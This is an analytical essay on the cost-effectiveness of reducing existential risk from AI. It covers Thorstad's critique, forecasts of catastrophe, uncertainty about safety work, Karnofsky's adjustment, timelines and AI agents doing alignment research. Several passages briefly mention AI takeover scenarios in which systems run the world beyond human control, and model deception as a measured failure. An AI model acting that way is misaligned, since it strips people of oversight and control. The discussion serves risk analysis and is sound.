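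Spending to reduce AI risk may still be worthwhile after this correction. With 8 billion people alive at any time, a century contains 800 billion years of human life. If AI is the only existential risk and $3 billion cuts that risk by 1% in relative terms, the spending saves 8 billion years of life at less than 40 cents each, whatever the initial risk. The malaria charity in Duffy's model spends about $52 per year of healthy life. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but accepts that it may still be valuable.

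Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the astronomical value of reducing risk. If a 10% relative cut applied to every century's risk instead of just this one's, it would still be worth only about 0.56 centuries of life at a 20% risk per century. Letting the value of a century grow with the square of time raises the figure much more, but mainly when the risk is low. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk per century is 20%, and almost 50,000 if it is 0.2%.

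### The reply that the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". New technology has made the present dangerous, but if people learn to manage it, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Surviving the next century or two would then secure a long future.

Thorstad accepts that this would work if the dangerous period were short and the later risk very low. The next table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk if each dangerous century carries a 20% risk. The first column applies Thorstad's formula to a single dangerous century, and the other columns are from the paper.

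| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for one weekend and a long life probably follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die even if they survive the weekend, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

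The disagreement is therefore about whether the risk will fall, how soon and how far. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a steep fall too weak. Ord hopes humanity will grow wiser, but gives few details about how. Countries might show such wisdom by acting together for everyone's sake. A country with 5% of the world's population would then have 20 times as many people to consider, while China and India, with more than 15% each, would have less than seven times as many. Thorstad thinks even a twentyfold increase in the reason to prevent extinction falls far short of what is needed.

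Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they value further consumption less and survival more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most of the feared dangers come from new technology. The result also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, but countries tend to leave the cost of global safety to one another.

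Another argument matters more for estimates about AI, but the paper sets it aside in a footnote as too complicated to address there. Advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. If so, there may be only one or two dangerous centuries, and the left side of the table applies. But an entity with that much power could also cause the permanent loss that safety work is meant to prevent.

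*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the far future matters to the calculation even for someone who isn't confident that the risk will fall, unless they think it has almost no chance of ever getting close to zero. The table supports this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%. That chance alone makes the 10% cut worth 1.6 centuries of life, 16 times its value if the risk stays at 20% forever. For this possibility to contribute less than the permanent risk does, its probability would have to be below about one in 1,600. Thorstad argues that the evidence for a fall is weak, which is a much more modest claim than that the probability is so low.

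This dispute affects what removing a basis point of risk by 2100 is worth, but not what it costs, so anyone estimating that cost can leave the dispute unresolved. Anyone estimating the cost of reducing total existential risk, as in the 2023 microdoom estimates, has to take a position on it.

### Four questions to ask of a claim

An endnote to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* suggests that 10,000 people determined to reduce the risks from AI could plausibly lower those risks by 1%. This would be at least as good as saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 lives for each person working on the problem.

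| Question | Answer for this claim | What another answer would give |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an average or a marginal effect? | An average of one microdoom per person | With logarithmic returns, about 1 microdoom for someone joining a field of 1,100, and 0.11 for someone joining a field of 10,000 |
| Is the cut absolute or relative? | Absolute, since 80 million is 1% of everyone alive | 800 lives per person, if the cut is relative and the risk is 10% |
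| Which years does it cover? | The note doesn't say | The equivalent of 2,200 lives, if the danger is spread evenly over a century and only people now alive count |
| Would the work have happened anyway? | The note doesn't say | 2,400 lives, if 30% of the work is additional |

The average happens to be about right for someone joining a field the size of the 2025 count. The second and fourth questions matter more. 80,000 Hours estimates that 8,000 lives is perhaps 20 times what a person could save by spending a career earning money to give to global health, so the donor would save about 400. If 30% of the researcher's work is additional and the 1% is an absolute reduction, the researcher saves 2,400 lives, six times as many as the donor. If the 1% is a relative cut in a 10% risk, the researcher saves 240, fewer than the donor.

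## Where the inputs come from and which way they may err

The 1% in 80,000 Hours' claim is a judgement, and so are many of the other numbers in these calculations. Nobody can look up the probability of catastrophe, or the share of it that safety work removes, the way they can check a salary or count an organisation's staff.

### The probability of catastrophe

Many estimates still use forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in relevant fields or "superforecasters", people with strong records on questions that resolve within about two years. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert at 3%. In a 2023 AI Impacts poll of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction.

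Tournament participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel of AI experts about a less extreme event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives one forecast for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. The institute and Rose Hadshar had already published the tournament's figures for the same event.

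| Who answered | Chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 10% |

A funder who uses the 2% or the 10% also accepts a forecast of how fast AI will improve. Both figures are for catastrophe rather than extinction. The tournament experts thought extinction a quarter as likely as this kind of catastrophe, and applying that ratio to the 10% would give a 2.5% chance of extinction.

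People who work on the problem give higher numbers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people before a summit in February 2026. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause, not only AI, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One commenter guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organiser agreed that the event selected for people focused on existential risk.

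The most alarming recent statement comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of a takeover within three years, in which AI systems run the world and people can't stop them. Days later he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen.

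An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. A commenter on the February survey put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 35%, and mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that it would kill about half of the people alive and have a 25% chance of ending in extinction. Together, those numbers imply an extinction risk of about 9%. Preventing a one-in-a-million chance of takeover would then save 4,000 lives in expectation, half the usual figure for a microdoom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also warns that people mean different things by "doom" and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

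### Which forecasters to believe

The tournament's early results give some reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about existential risk.

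Other findings suggest that the high estimates may be too high. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange possibilities seriously.

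The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be a factor of a thousand.

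*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* concludes that none of the combined forecasts looks reliable, partly because nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to distant events. Individual answers in the tournament varied far more than the medians suggest. With seven answers of exactly zero excluded, the 5th percentile for the risk of extinction from AI was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. If a grant removes the same share of the risk at either estimate, its price per basis point of risk removed differs between them by a factor of about 390,000.

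### Nobody has measured how much the work helps

There is even less evidence for the share of the risk that safety work removes. The next table converts four published judgements to the same unit, the relative reduction in risk from doubling the field.

| Source | Relative cut per doubling |
|---|---|
| Sempere, converted | About 0.3% |
| 80,000 Hours' older profile | 1% |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 3% on average, with a range of 0.1% to 10% |
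| Comment under Taylor's table | 5% to 10% |

Sempere estimated that the whole field had removed 0.01 to 2 percentage points of risk so far, and his median price implies about 0.3 points. Growing from one person to 1,730, the midpoint of his range, takes about 11 doublings, so each doubling removes 0.028 points, or 0.3% of a 10% risk. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk is also not based on any measurement. The highest figure in the table is more than 30 times the lowest, and no existing data can show which is closer to the truth.

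Even waiting until 2100 would not settle whether safety work had lowered the risk. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely, either that safety work achieved nothing and the risk was 10%, or that it lowered the risk from 10% to 9.5%. Survival is almost as likely on the first theory (90%) as on the second (90.5%), so if humanity survives, their confidence in the second should rise only from 50% to 50.14%.

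Observations of smaller steps would be more useful. Researchers could record how often developers adopt a published safety method, how much it reduces a measured failure such as deception, and how soon another team finds the same method independently. If developers adopt one method in five, and other teams would have found half of those in time, only a tenth of the published methods make a difference. An estimate that credits all of them is then ten times too high. Sempere suggests studying intermediate outcomes, such as whether lobbying gets a law passed, but most projects offer too few cases for a proper comparison.

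None of this would measure how far better behaviour in today's models lowers the chance of catastrophe from much stronger ones. Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The number of measured failures could therefore drop every year while the danger from later systems stayed the same.

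### How safety work could raise the risk

Most published estimates assume that safety work either lowers the risk or does nothing. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model is an exception, because by default 30% of the effects of its AI projects are harmful. Critics argue that much past work may have done harm by making AI easier to sell. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano helped invent it while leading alignment research at OpenAI, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

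Safety advocates may also have encouraged companies to build powerful AI by drawing attention to it, as Sempere fears. Training programmes might add to the problem, since one respondent to the February survey thought most AI safety fellowships serve as internships for the labs. Research on current models could draw people away from work that would matter more for superintelligence.

The reply that AI already gets plenty of attention is persuasive for grants made today, but not for estimates that divide up the field's past achievements. A funder can also choose research that seems unlikely to backfire, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), but the attention that safety work attracts could still do harm.

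Defenders can also say that companies would soon have developed the commercially useful methods themselves. This reduces both the harm and the credit attributable to safety researchers. If OpenAI would otherwise have taken a year longer to find a way to make models follow instructions, the safety researchers who found it first are responsible for only a year of its benefits.

The 2026 panel's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much acceleration would cancel the field's benefits. Catastrophe risk in those forecasts is eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, which implies about two points more extinction risk at the tournament experts' ratio of extinction to catastrophe. If safety work makes rapid progress one percentage point more likely, it adds about 0.02 points of extinction risk. To cancel the 0.3-point benefit in Sempere's median case, it would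 have to make rapid progress about 15 percentage points more likely. That is a large effect for a small field, though not absurd if its research did make chatbots commercially viable.

An estimate can include the chance of harm with one extra factor. If *q* is the probability that the work does harm, and the harm is *h* times as large as the benefit would have been, the share of the original estimate that remains is

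*1 − q × (1 + h)*

The table applies this to a project that would cost $10 million per basis point if it were certain to help.

| Chance of harm | Share left if harm equals benefit | Price per basis point | Share left if harm is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | $12.5 million | 60% |
| 25% | 50% | $20 million | 0% |
| 40% | 20% | $50 million | −60% |
| 50% | 0% | None | −100% |

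A 10% chance that the work does as much harm as it would otherwise do good lowers the estimate by a fifth, which is small compared with the 30-fold disagreement about how much the work helps. A 50% chance cancels the benefit. The chance of harm matters most to someone who thinks the odds are close to even or that the harm would be much larger than the benefit. For that person, a higher estimate of the risk removed doesn't help, because the possible harm grows in proportion.

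### Karnofsky's adjustment

An estimate can also be too high because its evidence is weak, even if its author had no bias. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not as good as one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. With these added, three five-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

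Karnofsky would treat charities the same way. A donor starts with a prior, meaning a view of how cost-effective such projects usually are, and averages it with the new estimate. Each is weighted by one divided by its variance, so an uncertain estimate gets little weight. In Karnofsky's example, the prior is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. The weighted average is 5 if the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, but only about 0.1 if the error's standard deviation is 10.

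For prices, it makes more sense to average orders of magnitude. Suppose a funder expects a typical project to cost $1 billion per basis point, give or take a factor of ten, and a model estimates $10 million per basis point for a particular project.

| Typical error in the model | Adjusted median price per basis point |
|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | $25 million |
| A factor of 10 | $100 million |
| A factor of 100 | $400 million |

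If Sempere's published range is a 90% interval, the same prior raises his median for AI safety research from $27 million to about $126 million. The original median easily meets the strict end of Zhang's funding bar, but the adjusted one narrowly misses it.

The method's weakness is that people disagree about the prior. Karnofsky conceded that the prior depends on which other projects a donor compares with, and he declined to name a prior for charity. If the funder in the table took Zhang's $100 million as typical, a model with a tenfold error would give an adjusted price of $32 million. If the funder instead took the asteroid survey's price of $21 trillion as typical, the same model would give about $14 billion.

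A commenter on Karnofsky's post found the same problem in global health. Suppose an estimate of $100 per life puts a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity then saves a life for $260 if most charities' cost-effectiveness falls within one order of magnitude, or for $4,500 if it spans four.

Critics also objected to the bell curve in Karnofsky's example, which makes extreme results almost impossible. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones, and a bell-curve prior would have ruled that out. Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior but thought the right distribution often has a different shape, partly because some projects do harm.

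Discounting Sempere's estimate could also adjust for scepticism twice, because his belief that the field has removed less than five percentage points of risk presumably already reflects some scepticism about large claims. Karnofsky later said he had not meant to rule out existential-risk charities, only those that rely on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff and give no strong argument that they can make a difference.

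His method does show why it matters where an estimate came from. Suppose four models each put the price at $10 million, with a typical error of a factor of 100. If their errors are independent, the adjusted price falls from $400 million with one model to $100 million with all four. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the modelers read each other's work, it falls only to about $270 million.

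### Fewer years to work

Expectations of when powerful AI will arrive affect several inputs. In the February survey, the median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. In November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. The table shows how many years of a ten-year career a researcher can expect to complete before AGI arrives. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a one-in-three chance repeats every year.

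| When the career starts | Even chance of AGI within seven years | One-in-three chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6.7 years | 2.9 years |
| In two years | 5.5 years | 1.3 years |
| In five years | 4.1 years | 0.4 years |

Short timelines reduce the value of student programmes most, because their graduates may start work too late to help. Hiring people who can contribute immediately loses much less of its value.

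However, each researcher-year may remove more risk if the danger arrives sooner. If each doubling of total research removes the same share of the risk, a researcher-year removes less the larger that total is when the danger arrives. At 21% annual growth, the field will have accumulated about 7,300 researcher-years by 2027 and more than 15,000 by 2031. A researcher-year would therefore remove about twice as much risk if the danger came in 2027 as it would if the danger came in 2031, provided that developers had time to use the results.

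### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now do some alignment research. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while they are rapidly improving one another. The safety leaders at the February summit disagreed about whether automated alignment research is a real strategy or merely a hope.

The researcher-year is becoming a less useful unit. Suppose 1,500 people work in a field that has accumulated 6,500 researcher-years, the risk is 10%, and each doubling of that total removes 5% of the remaining risk. The table compares an ordinary year with one in which agents multiply everyone's output by ten.

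| | People alone | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Research added in the year, in human researcher-years | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Relative cut in risk | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| Microdooms averted by one more person that year | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Microdooms averted by one earlier year of human work | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The third row applies only if each new person can direct agents as productively as the others do. If computing power is the limit, another researcher adds much less, and the money may do more good spent on computing. The bottom row suggests that earlier human research loses most of its value, but some of that research may be needed to make the agents' work trustworthy enough to use.

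The tenfold figure also assumes that people can tell the agents' good research from the bad. If checking takes so long that people can use only a tenth of what the agents produce, the field gains nothing over working without the agents and still has to pay for the computing. Developers can also use the same agents to build stronger models faster, which would leave less time for safety research.
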